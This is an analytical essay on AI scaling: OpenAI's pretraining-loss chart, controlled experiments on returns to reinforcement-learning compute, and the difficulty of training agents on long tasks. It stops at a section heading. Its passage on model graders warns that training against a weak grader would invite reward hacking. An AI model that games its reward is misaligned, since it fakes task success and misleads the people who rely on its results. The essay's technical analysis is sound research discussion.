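In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that an ordinary explanation may be enough: OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated human research, and then scaled up in a few steps, which may have overlapped, on computers it already had. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it had a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest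 named model on the chart. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time for these steps. gw isn't certain that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

If gw is right, part of the fall was a one-off, because a company can use up its backlog of unused ideas and idle compute only once. The decline would then slow to whatever rate new research and new data centres allow, and a line through 2026 would give too early a date for the 0.68 to 0.7 window. Even so, gw's account supports Pachocki on one point, since it implies that pretraining could still produce large gains during the years when it appeared to have stalled.

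Reports from the end of 2024 fit both views. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected accounts from Bloomberg and The Information that large training runs at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had disappointed. OpenAI's model, Orion, which it later released as GPT-4.5, beat earlier models by much less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. Companies also had a commercial reason to prefer smaller models. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its largest model, Claude 3 Opus, and $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outperformed Opus on several benchmarks.

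### Weaknesses of the measure

OpenAI's test set is a fixed, held-out sample of its own code. Because the sample is private, the answers are unlikely to have leaked into the pretraining corpus. But a developer can make a model better at predicting code by adding more code to the corpus, without making it better at anything else. Raschka names the proportion of code in the training mix as one source of future gains. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor proxy for the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data, and says he published this series because OpenAI relies on it most.

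A change of tokenizer may distort the middle of the series. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a larger one, o200k, for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the change. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text contains. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.91 on a text of 10,000 tokens, for a total loss of 9,100. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 9,700 tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well has a log-perplexity of 9,100/9,700, or 0.938. That 3% change in the token count raises log-perplexity by 0.028, the same as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

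If OpenAI made no correction and the new tokenizer does produce fewer tokens on its code, GPT-4o's base was better than GPT-4's by more than the chart shows. The flat years would then hide some real progress in pretraining. Suleyman suggests that companies report bits per byte instead, which removes the problem:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L \times N_{\text{tokens}}}{\ln 2 \times N_{\text{bytes}}}$$

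Here $L$ is the log-perplexity, and the two $N$s are the lengths of the test text in tokens and in bytes. The number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer. For example, a log-perplexity of 0.819 at four bytes per token gives about 0.30 bits per byte.

According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and he adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. The age of the code could produce such an artifact. If OpenAI took the sample recently, the code uses newer programming libraries that models pretrained in 2023 had never seen but models pretrained in 2026 had, so some of the 2026 fall would reflect fresher data. A different worry is that OpenAI's models score well because the company has tuned them for years towards code like its own. Microsoft's result is modest evidence against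 this, because MAI-2 came out far below 0.9 even though Microsoft presumably had no such history with the test.

Nobody knows how low the score can go, either. The loss is the sum of two parts:

$$L = H + D$$

$H$ is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor, and $D$ is the model's avoidable error. Programmers choose some names and comments arbitrarily, so $H$ is above zero. If $H$ were 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have cut the avoidable error from 0.31 to 0.16, almost in half. If $H$ were 0.30, the same fall would have cut it by only a quarter. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach $H$, and small improvements in the score to then correspond to larger gains in intelligence. This is plausible, but it makes the measure harder to test, because a slowing curve could mean either that pretraining had stopped producing gains or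 that each improvement in the score had become more valuable.

### The flat years

Mowshowitz bases his case for post-training on the part of the chart that Pachocki discusses least, the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's models improved greatly at nearly the same loss. He makes an exception only for GPT-4.5, which was larger. He thinks log-perplexity leaves out at least half the picture but is still well worth publishing.

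In his reply, Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149, at practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the same four scores and Kaplan's conclusion that a limit based on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the stronger model.

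Anthropic's models followed a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. The two companies' loss curves can be compared only in shape. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that their heights aren't comparable because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

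The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is the best evidence in these figures for Pachocki's view. OpenAI released both as ordinary chat models without long reasoning, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o is the best evidence against him. Both comparisons are confounded, because OpenAI changed its post-training between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and o3 used far more tokens per answer than GPT-4o.

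Pretraining may also have contributed to a gain between two models with equal pretraining loss. SemiAnalysis claimed in 2024 that Anthropic had successfully trained a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and used it, instead of releasing it, to generate training data and help score answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, some of the Sonnet models' progress came from Opus's pretraining and reached them through post-training.

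Pachocki can accept all of these numbers. He lists the failure to register reasoning among his measure's weaknesses, and would say that RL was drawing out an ability already present at 0.91. But this reply fits any result, because it credits a gain in capability to pretraining if loss fell and to elicitation by RL if loss stayed flat. The claim is testable only if it implies that RL on a fixed base model should eventually stop producing new abilities, however much compute it gets. Testing this requires comparing models before and after RL.

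### Did lower loss cause the new abilities?

Over any long period, loss falls, budgets grow, training data improve and models get better at nearly everything. Two quantities that both change steadily over time will correlate even if neither causes the other. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but asks how much of the correlation comes from everything improving at once. By the time OpenAI reached 0.76, it presumably also had more RL compute and better environments, and could use more tokens per problem.

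The thresholds were also identified after the fact, and any falling score will have some value whenever a new ability appears. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores, and Pachocki agrees that this was not clear beforehand. Pachocki did make his forecast for 0.68 to 0.7 in advance, but he names no particular ability, so almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm it.

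A better test is whether capability improves faster when pretraining loss falls faster. In 2024, capability sped up while OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew 90% faster from April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers put more effort into RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of capability sped up, and that reasoning models seemed to be the cause.

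The 2026 fall in loss is the reverse case. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024) separates the index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed about constant, while Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up later because it adopted large-scale RL for reasoning later. On that reading, OpenAI's loss began falling seven times as fast in 2026 without a matching second acceleration in its measured capability.

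This is evidence against a tight link between loss and general capability, but it isn't decisive. Some of the models with the lowest loss had little weight in the index because they were new or still unreleased. Benchmarks can also miss the sort of ability Pachocki has in mind, since a test made of problems with known answers can't measure whether a model can solve open ones.

Small-scale controlled experiments support a causal role for pretraining. Shen and colleagues found that chess models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. OpenAI could run a similar experiment by giving identical RL to base models with pretraining losses of 0.90 and 0.76, then testing both on the same open problems, but it has not published one. Outsiders could make a rougher comparison using Microsoft's figure of 0.819 for MAI-2. If loss largely determines what a model can do after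 post-training, MAI-2 should come close to GPT-5.6 Sol once Microsoft has matched OpenAI's post-training. A persistent gap would suggest that post-training contributes more than Pachocki allows.

Even a proven causal link would not show how much capability pretraining will add in future. OpenAI plotted loss against date, and Raschka would like to see the same chart against training FLOP. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 2026 fall in loss came from bigger runs and how much from better methods. OpenAI's chart therefore can't settle Ord's comparison of the gains from another tenfold increase in pretraining compute and another tenfold increase in RL. IT之家 reports a hint from Kaplan that progress did not come only from bigger runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, no more than the largest runs had already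 used by May 2025.

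## What experiments show about returns to more reinforcement learning

Ord's estimate of how fast scores climb with RL compute depends on a few points from OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3. Since autumn 2025, several research groups have run RL on language models under controlled conditions, recorded the compute and fitted formulas to the scores. Most held back some data, such as the later part of a run or the largest model's results, and checked whether the formula predicted it. Scores in these runs rose more smoothly than RL's reputation for instability suggests. But formulas that fit the same data equally well can give very different forecasts, and the controlled runs were far smaller than leading developers' current RL runs.

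### A curve that levels off

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems with checkable answers, and kept 1,000 of the problems for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem, and the researchers recorded its pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct. They fitted this curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

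$R(C)$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours of RL, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and the exponent $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then hardly at all. The formula assumes one base model and one set of training problems.

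Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the results of their longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued the run to 100,000. The pass rate stayed close to the prediction, and the fitted ceiling was 0.645. They repeated the test on Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000, and its ceiling was 0.71.

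The power law that researchers normally use for pretraining, $R = A - D/C^B$ with $D$ a constant, did much worse. It also has a ceiling, but when Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of the long run, the estimated ceiling was 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 in both cases.

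The 100,000-GPU-hour run is a weaker test of prediction than its size suggests. With the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The second half therefore tested whether the model would stay near a plateau it had almost reached. The run is good evidence that the plateau was real, but it gives little evidence of how early anyone could have found it.

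### Different methods, different ceilings

Khatri and colleagues also found that the ceiling depends on how developers run RL. One program generated the rollouts and another updated the parameters, and slight differences in how the two rounded numbers distorted the updates. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers to reduce this distortion raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Increasing the number of rollouts in each update from 768 to 2,048 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, and so did letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. These gains are larger than the noise, since the ceilings from three repeats of the same run differed by about 0.015 at most.

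The team combined its best choices into one recipe, called ScaleRL, and then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these variants reached nearly the same ceiling, within 0.02, but more slowly, so a single poor choice in a mostly sound recipe mainly slows training. A recipe with several poor choices can fail outright. For example, DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours in these tests because too many rollouts hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

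A method that looks better in a short run can also do worse in a longer one. Suppose the models trained with the two batch sizes both start at a pass rate of 20%. After 10,000 GPU-hours, or about a week on a modest cluster, the fitted curves put the smaller batch at 58% and the larger at 41%. The curves cross at around 45,000 hours, and by 100,000 the larger batch leads by 63% to 61%.

For Ord's forecast, this means that better methods can raise the ceiling as well as steepen the slope.

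### What ten times more compute buys

The fitted values for the longest run are $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$ GPU-hours. With the same assumed starting point of 20%, the model can gain 44.5 percentage points in all. The share of that gain it has made after $C$ GPU-hours is:

$$s(C) = \frac{1}{1 + (10{,}909/C)^{1.70}}$$

At 10,000 GPU-hours, the bracket is 1.09. Raised to the power 1.70, it becomes 1.16, so $s$ is 1/2.16, or 46%. The pass rate is 20 + 0.46 × 44.5, or about 40.6%. The table repeats the calculation for larger budgets. Its last column shows what someone with only the first two readings would forecast by drawing a straight line through them on a logarithmic chart.

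| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of possible gain | Pass rate on the fitted curve | Pass rate on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| 100,000 | 97.7% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 64.5% | 86.4% |
| 10,000,000 | Nearly 100% | 64.5% | 109.3% |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours raises the pass rate by 23 points. The next tenfold increase takes 900,000 more GPU-hours and raises it by one point. On a straight line, that increase would add another 23 points, and extending the line further would give an impossible pass rate above 100%. A straight-line trend therefore has to bend eventually on any test with a maximum score, but the maximum score doesn't determine where.

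The fitted curve is also steep. With $B = 1.70$, a model goes from 10% to 90% of its possible gain when compute increases about 13-fold. The scores that OpenAI plotted for o1 and o3 rose over a 10,000-fold range of compute, which is too wide for a single curve this steep. Either $B$ was much lower in OpenAI's runs, or OpenAI changed its methods and tasks and raised the possible gain each time.

### A power law across model sizes

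Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, asked how the returns change with the size of the model. They used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran GRPO on more than 50,000 maths problems, trained 63 models in all, and tested them on 500 problems that they had held back. Their formula concerns the failure rate $L$, the share of test problems that the model gets wrong:

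$$\log L(N,X) = -k(N)\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, and $X$ is either the RL compute or the number of training problems. $E(N)$ sets the starting level for a model with $N$ parameters. The slope $k(N)$ measures how efficiently the model learns. It grows with $N$ but levels off towards a maximum, $K_{\max}$, and reaches half of $K_{\max}$ when $N$ equals $N_0$.

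Under this law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the failure rate by the same proportion. If $k$ were 0.1, each tenfold increase would reduce the failure rate to 79% of its previous value. A failure rate of 60% would fall to 48%, then 38%, then 30%. The pass rate would keep rising as compute grew, but by slightly less each time, first by 12 points, then 10, then 8.

Tan and colleagues fitted $K_{\max}$ and $N_0$ on the models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and used them to predict how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn, which closely matched the actual run. They also predicted the later part of individual runs from the early steps. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, although these models scored lower than the Qwen models. The largest Llama model peaked at about 50% on the test problems, compared with about 59% for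 the largest Qwen model.

The power law has no ceiling below 100%, which makes it risky to extrapolate. In a long training run by Khatri and colleagues, the model levelled off at around 65%, while a power law fitted to the first half of the data pointed to 100%. The Qwen runs may have stopped before any levelling-off became visible.

The result on model size is probably more reliable, because it comes from comparing models, not from extrapolating a curve. Beyond 32 billion parameters, extra size added little to learning efficiency. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one because each training step used less compute, so it could take more steps. If the pattern holds for still larger models, developers can't count on size to keep making RL more productive. Longer pretraining, however, made performance rise faster with added RL in the chess experiments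 of Shen and colleagues.

### A ceiling or an endless line

Many recent results come with a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve. Under this log-linear law, which the chess experiments also used, every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. The two laws look opposed, but the line is what the S-shaped curve looks like from close up. The slope of the S-shaped curve, in points per tenfold increase, is:

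$$\frac{dR}{d\log_{10}C} = 2.30\,B\,(A - R_0)\,s(1-s)$$

The slope depends on $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 when the model has made half of its possible gain and 0.21 when it has made 30% or 70%. Between 30% and 70%, the slope varies by only 16%, so even slightly noisy measurements look like a straight line. This stretch covers a 2.7-fold increase in compute with $B = 1.70$, and would cover a 30-fold increase with $B = 0.5$. Near the ceiling, at $s = 0.98$, the slope is only 8% of its maximum.

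Shen and colleagues chose the straight line because they judged that nobody can reliably estimate a ceiling from a run that hasn't begun to flatten. Their law therefore isn't evidence against a ceiling.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 maths problems and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Each step used 512 problems with 16 rollouts each. Both laws, when fitted to the first 200 steps, explained more than 99% of the variation on average. The researchers then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours.

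The maths-only model stayed closer to the straight line. The model that also trained on programming flattened, and the curve with a ceiling predicted its average score better than the straight line, which overshot by a growing amount. The two runs supported opposite forecasts despite having the same base model, method and budget. One pair of runs is too little evidence to attribute the flattening to the programming problems, but it does show that a good fit over the first 200 steps was not enough to choose between the forecasts.

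Cheng, Huang and colleagues also suggest why both laws work. In their simplified model, RL mostly changes how often a language model picks a workable strategy for a problem. If that probability changes by no more than 30 percentage points, either formula stays within 1% of the true path. Forecasts well beyond that range depend on which formula the forecaster chose.

### Straight lines in commercial training

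Two companies have reported steady log-linear gains from RL on their own models. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the share of training tasks that the model solves in one attempt and the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts both rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks the model had not trained on. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps" for a model with about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 35 billion for each token. Microsoft's model had seen no worked reasoning from any other model before RL began, so the climb started from a low level.

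These are the largest models since o3 for which a developer has described the shape of the RL curve, and their results favour the optimists. This evidence has limited weight because both companies were presenting their own products, and Meta plotted its curve against steps without saying how much compute a step used. If rollouts grow longer during training, as they did for R1-Zero, the line is still straight when plotted against compute, but shallower.

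As scores rise, the tests also leave less room for the trend to continue. MAI-Thinking-1 ended at 97% on the 2025 AIME, so more training could add at most three points there. It scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, where scores could level off anywhere above that. The steady gains show that these companies had not yet reached a plateau, but not how far away it was.

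### Problems, attempts and steps

Whether a run flattens also depends on how the developer divides its compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this with about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips and three models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute in rollouts, which split into three factors:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

$B_p$ is the number of problems in each update, $n$ is the number of attempts at each problem, and $M$ is the number of updates. The experiments used values of $n$ from 8 to 2,048 on two sets of maths problems, one easy and one hard. The base model solved the easy problems in 30–60% of its attempts and the hard ones in at most about 6%.

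Runs with few attempts per problem improved quickly and then levelled off. Runs with many attempts started more slowly but kept improving for longer, so the best number of attempts rose with the compute budget. It rose to 512 on the easy problems, where 2,048 attempts did no better, and stopped rising at a much lower number on the hard problems. The model learns nothing from extra attempts at a problem it never solves, so the compute was better used for more updates on problems it sometimes solved.

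A developer who fixes $n$, the number of attempts per problem, and trains for longer will therefore see a plateau that partly reflects the choice of $n$. If the developer raises $n$ as the budget grows, training moves from one S-shaped curve to the next, and the best results at each budget can keep improving after each individual curve has flattened. This may be one reason why companies that keep adjusting their training see straight lines, while Khatri and colleagues, who used a fixed recipe, found a ceiling. They also found that the number of attempts hardly mattered, but they compared only 8 to 32 attempts per problem and kept the total batch size fixed.

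Raising $n$ can't fully make up for a shortage of problems. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues cut the easy set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best $n$ was 256. Going to 512 made results on new problems worse because the model overfit the training problems. Tan and colleagues, however, found that a model could repeat the same problems 25 times with no clear loss, as long as the total amount of practice stayed the same, but 100 repeats led to overfitting.

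Much of the flattening in controlled runs may therefore come from using one fixed set of tasks. Developers can delay it by buying or building new environments, but GPU-hours don't include that cost.

In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues compared many ways of splitting the same total compute budget between pretraining and RL. At small budgets, the best split put nearly all the compute into pretraining, because RL couldn't make up for a weak starting point. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. This fits the industry's move towards more RL, though a small chess model is weak evidence for the exact share that would be best in a commercial one. When models were scored on 16 attempts at each puzzle instead of one, RL helped much less, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

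### Gains outside the training tasks

These curves measure progress on problems similar to those in training, except where researchers added other tests. Returns on those tests were harder to predict. Tan and colleagues found that RL on maths improved scores on four other maths tests, from school word problems to the AIME. It helped only marginally with programming and graduate-level science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

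Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both models improved at maths, but on many other tests one model's scores rose while the other's fell. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not improve its results on all tests. The team's fitted formulas forecast maths scores well but were much less reliable for programming and planning.

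These results support Ord's expectation of narrow gains from RL more than Amodei's report of broad transfer, at least for RL on one or two subjects. Nobody has published a controlled experiment with training tasks as varied as Amodei's argument requires.

### Two games without language models

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind extended their predictions much further. They trained small neural networks from scratch, rather than language models, to play two video games whose levels change each time: Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, fights and explores dungeons. Such runs take so little compute that researchers can repeat them ten times and scale them up a hundredfold.

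The average game score rose unevenly with compute and made a poor basis for forecasts. The team instead used an Elo rating, the relative skill score familiar from chess. It ran every trained agent on the same 1,024 levels, counted the agent with the higher score on a level as the winner, and calculated ratings from the results, with a player that moved at random set to zero. The ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

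$$\text{Elo}^*(C) = d\,\log_{10}C + a$$

Here $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $d$ is 241 for Starpilot and 224 for Craftax, and $a$ is a constant for each game. In Starpilot, ten times more compute adds 241 points, so the resulting agent should beat its predecessor on about 80% of levels.

Zheng and colleagues fitted the line to compute budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, then trained agents with 10 and 100 times the largest budget.

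| Game | Training compute | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The largest Craftax run reached 54.0% of the maximum score, against a previous published best of 20.6%. The forecasts held up well for such a long extrapolation, but at 10¹⁹ FLOP they were about 80 points too high in both games. The agents were only as strong as the forecast line predicted for a little under half that compute. The two misses could be the start of a bend in the trend or could be chance.

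An Elo rating is also relative and has no fixed maximum, so it can keep rising as long as each new agent beats the last, whereas a pass rate can't go above 100%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the rating has no direct meaning in terms of the task. A steady rise in Elo therefore supports the optimists less than a steady rise in tasks solved would.

They also doubt that such laws exist for arbitrary environments, because in Craftax the best network size didn't grow steadily with compute. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and beat it again at 10¹⁵. They conjecture that agents first learned to fight enemies, which is easy, and then learned to enter a dungeon, which earns more. Fighting isn't necessary to enter the first dungeon, so the agents would have stopped doing it. Because the agents were replacing one skill with another, they would not have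 needed a larger network, and the smaller network would have gotten more practice from the same compute.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues saw a similar effect in language models. Among problems that the base model had solved 30–60% of the time, RL reduced the success rate on some to near zero while improving the rest. If rewards for some tasks can interfere with learning others, a developer that trains on thousands of environments at once may not get the smooth curve that a single set of maths problems produces.

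### The distance to frontier scale

Khatri and colleagues' 100,000 GPU-hour run used about as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's R1-Zero. It ran on Nvidia GB200 chips, each roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100. At Epoch AI's assumed utilisation for RL, the run used between 5 × 10²² and 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Using half of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run for RL would take roughly 250 to 1,000 times as much compute.

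| Study | Largest run | How far it tested its formula |
|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | 100,000 GPU-hours, 8 billion parameters | 2 times the compute (2.8 times on Llama 4 Scout) |
| Tan and colleagues | 72 billion parameters, about 50,000 problems | From 32 billion to 72 billion parameters |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | 2.9 million rollouts, 14 billion parameters | Nearly 2 times the compute |
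| Zheng and colleagues (games) | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 100 times the compute |

The language-model studies tested their formulas over two- to threefold increases in compute, and only the game study tested a hundredfold increase. A forecaster has to extend a curve several hundredfold to get from the largest of these runs to the frontier. Over that range, the fitted curve from the longest run predicts a gain of about one point, while a straight line through the same early results predicts a score far above the test's maximum.

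The experiments differ from developers' training in their tasks as much as in their budgets. The language models in these experiments mostly solved maths problems in a single answer that could be checked against a key, whereas developers now also train models to use tools and work on large programming projects. A ceiling on a fixed set of maths problems doesn't apply to a developer that keeps adding harder tasks. The smooth curves may not apply either, because those longer tasks give the model far fewer results to learn from for each token it writes.

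## Whether training on outcomes can extend to tasks lasting days or weeks

A model can attempt a contest problem in minutes, and a program can check the answer at once. Developers also want agents that can run a research project or build a large piece of software, which takes people days or weeks. An agent trained only on final results gets no feedback until it finishes the whole task. As tasks get longer, the same chips complete fewer attempts, a smaller share of those attempts succeed, and it gets harder to tell which steps led to the result.

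### Ten minutes and a week on the same hardware

Suppose a developer can run 1,000 rollouts at once. In a week, the cluster finishes about a million rollouts if each takes ten minutes, but only 1,000 if each takes a week. The chips generate the same number of tokens either way. By Ord's limit, a pass-or-fail rollout supplies at most one bit, so the short tasks can supply about a thousand times as much information.

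This cluster could run 5.3 million rollouts, as many as R1-Zero used, in a little over five weeks if each took ten minutes. With week-long tasks it would need 102 years, so finishing within a year would take about a hundred times as much hardware.

Success also becomes rarer. Suppose the model gets through any ten-minute stretch without a fatal mistake 99% of the time. A week contains 1,008 such stretches, so its chance of finishing the week is:

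$$P = 0.99^{1008} \approx 0.00004$$

That is one success in about 25,000 attempts, which would take the cluster 25 weeks. With 99.9% reliability per stretch, the chance would be 36%, and the model could learn from the task straight away. This calculation assumes that every mistake is final and independent of the others, so it underestimates the chance of success for an agent that notices and repairs its errors and overestimates it for one that loses track of its own work.

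The remaining difficulty is what *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes as the credit assignment problem: a single reward at the end has to be traced back to the few decisions that earned it. Say that half the rollouts make a certain choice, that the overall success rate is near 50%, and that the choice raises the chance of success by $\delta$. To see the effect at twice the level of the noise, a developer needs about this many rollouts:

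$$n \approx \frac{4}{\delta^2}$$

It takes 400 rollouts to detect that a choice raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. In a long task with many decisions, each probably matters less, and detecting a one-point effect takes 40,000 rollouts. RL doesn't explicitly compare rollouts with and without a given choice, but its updates have to average out the same noise.

| 1,000 rollouts at a time | Ten-minute task | Week-long task |
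|---|---|---|
| Rollouts finished in a week | 1,008,000 | 1,000 |
| Time to repeat R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts | 5.3 weeks | 102 years |
| Chance of success at 99% reliability per ten minutes | 99% | 0.004% |
| Time to detect a choice worth one point | 6.7 hours | 40 weeks |

### Rewards before the end

The obvious remedy is to reward steps along the way. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) surveys several versions. One trains a second network, a process reward model, to score each action by its progress towards the goal. Another estimates the value of a step by continuing from it several times and counting how many attempts succeed.

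These methods save some compute but use more elsewhere. *Self-Credit* (2026) notes that they usually need extra rollouts or information available only after the task is over. If a developer restarts a rollout four times from each of nine evenly spaced points, the 36 restarts cover half the task on average, which adds as much compute as 18 full rollouts. That is three hours of extra work for a ten-minute task and more than four months for a week-long one, although the restarts can run in parallel.

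Another approach takes less compute because it reuses existing rollouts instead of generating more. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt, which is coarse, with credit for single steps, which is noisy. The mixture for each step depends on the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote there. This method had the highest average success rates of those compared. But the tests were simulated household chores and online shopping, with models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about tasks that last a week.

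When no program can check the work, developers can use another model as the grader, but it has to read a very long record and judge it well enough to train on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a METR test in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training against a grader like that would invite reward hacking. Step-by-step grading is also open to Silver and Sutton's objection that a judge marks down good strategies it doesn't understand.

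Developers could also train models on real use. Patel estimates on the Dwarkesh Podcast that 30–50% of a developer's compute goes to serving users and currently does almost nothing to improve the model. He thinks this wastes the most valuable data, because only deployment shows what organisations want from a model and which mistakes it makes when they use it. Cursor already trains on its customers' reactions. But a customer's project happens only once, so the developer can't compare 16 attempts at it as DeepSeek did with maths problems. A reaction is also a weaker signal than an outcome, since a user may accept work and discover a fault in it a month later.

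### Repeatable as well as checkable

Patel thinks a clear check is only half of what RL needs from a task. The task also has to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that starts in the same state each time. A programming task meets this condition easily because the developer can copy a software project with a missing feature a thousand times and give each copy to a separate agent.

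Patel's test case is computer use, in which a model operates websites and ordinary applications. Success is often easy to verify, for example by checking whether the right item was ordered. Yet models have improved at computer use much more slowly than at programming and mathematics. His explanation is that a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Developers instead have to build copies of Gmail, Slack and other applications, which still takes a lot of human labour.

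Patel mentions two other possible causes of slow progress in computer use. Models see far less good visual data in pretraining than text, and video uses up their context quickly. Either could slow progress even if perfect copies of every website existed, which complicates his explanation. He also expects computer use to improve a great deal once models can write accurate copies themselves. If that happened without much change in the base models, it would be good evidence for his explanation.

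Patel uses the case mainly to argue about harder skills. Nobody can copy a market, a court case or an election and run it a thousand times with small changes to the agent's behaviour. The result may take years to arrive, and by then the conditions will have changed. Because models learn inefficiently from each attempt, he doubts that they could master such skills from the few attempts available.

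Length and lack of repeatability are separate obstacles to training. A week-long programming project or a long mathematical proof is slow to practise but perfectly repeatable. A sales call may take only ten minutes, but a real customer won't start it over. More hardware helps with slow, repeatable tasks, but for tasks like the sales call, a developer needs either a convincing simulation of the customer or skills that carry over from other tasks.

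### The market in environments

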